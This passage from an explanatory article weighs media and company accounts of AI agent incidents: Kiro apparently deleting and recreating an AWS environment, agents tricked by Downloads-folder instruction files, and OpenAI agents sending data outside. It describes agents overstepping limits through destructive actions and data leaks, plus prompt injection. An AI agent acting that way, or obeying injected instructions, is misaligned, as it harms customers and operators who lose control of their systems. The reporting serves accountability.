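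TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* exaggerates in a different way. The headline calls the file rogue, but the article says that an agent "was tricked into going rogue". It later correctly describes the attack, which uses instruction files in the Downloads folder, as a variation on prompt injection. An agent that obeys a stranger's instructions has a serious weakness, but it is nearly the opposite of an agent acting on its own plans.

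### Kiro and the AWS outage

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder because both accounts may be largely true. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused an AWS outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* compares the newspaper's account with Amazon's replies to journalists, and Amazon's published rebuttal gives the company's full version.

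| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | One cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Permissions | The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and nobody else had to approve the change | The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
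| Second outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

In its published statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand, and it told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence". An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but Amazon doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to do so to fix a problem. The deletion happened because the agent chose to carry it out and had the permissions to do so.

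In the terms used here, the December outage was a misconfiguration combined with a bad decision by the agent. No attacker was involved, and neither side claims that Kiro knew it was exceeding its permission. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* therefore overstates the case when its headline describes the tool as "running amok". The article also attributes both outages to Kiro. Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI" understates the agent's role. The company responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, which suggests it knew the problem went beyond one engineer's settings.

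The two sides may disagree less about the second outage than it seems. The Decoder reports that Amazon had earlier said the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that something happened internally. The senior employee who told the Financial Times about two outages also called them small and "entirely foreseeable".

Wang and colleagues reran incidents in Codex and Claude Code, apparently including the December outage. Neither product repeated the deletion, but six sessions are far too few to show that the mistake is rare, and their reconstruction may lack whatever led Kiro to start from scratch.

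### Who takes the blame

Higgins objects to "rogue" mainly because it excuses companies. When OpenAI wrote that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", the wording made the agents responsible for something OpenAI had built, started and failed to watch. Newport also suspects a commercial motive, since describing a product as frightening makes it sound powerful in a way that admitting the company's negligence would not.

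Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies change how they describe their AI systems depending on the harm. If the harm is spectacular, she said, they present the system as autonomous and surprising and themselves as its worried guardians, but if it is mundane, they describe the system as a mere tool that somebody misused. Molnar calls this "responsibility laundering". OpenAI's "warning shot" resembles the first description, and Amazon's statement about Kiro fits the second almost exactly.

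Blaming the model isn't always convenient, though. Anthropic's change of mind about its own break-ins made the company look worse, because it trained the models and sells two of them. Amazon likewise sells Kiro, so it had good commercial reasons to say the agent was not the cause.

The word "rogue" may matter little in court. The Week (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent subpoenas to OpenAI under existing consumer-protection law, and sees this as an early sign that "the model went rogue" won't work as a defence for much longer. A subpoena only demands information, so it is too early to tell whether that defence will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, even if nobody intended it and even if it happens during internal tests. Under that rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face the same compensation whether its agents were rogue, reckless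 or badly contained.
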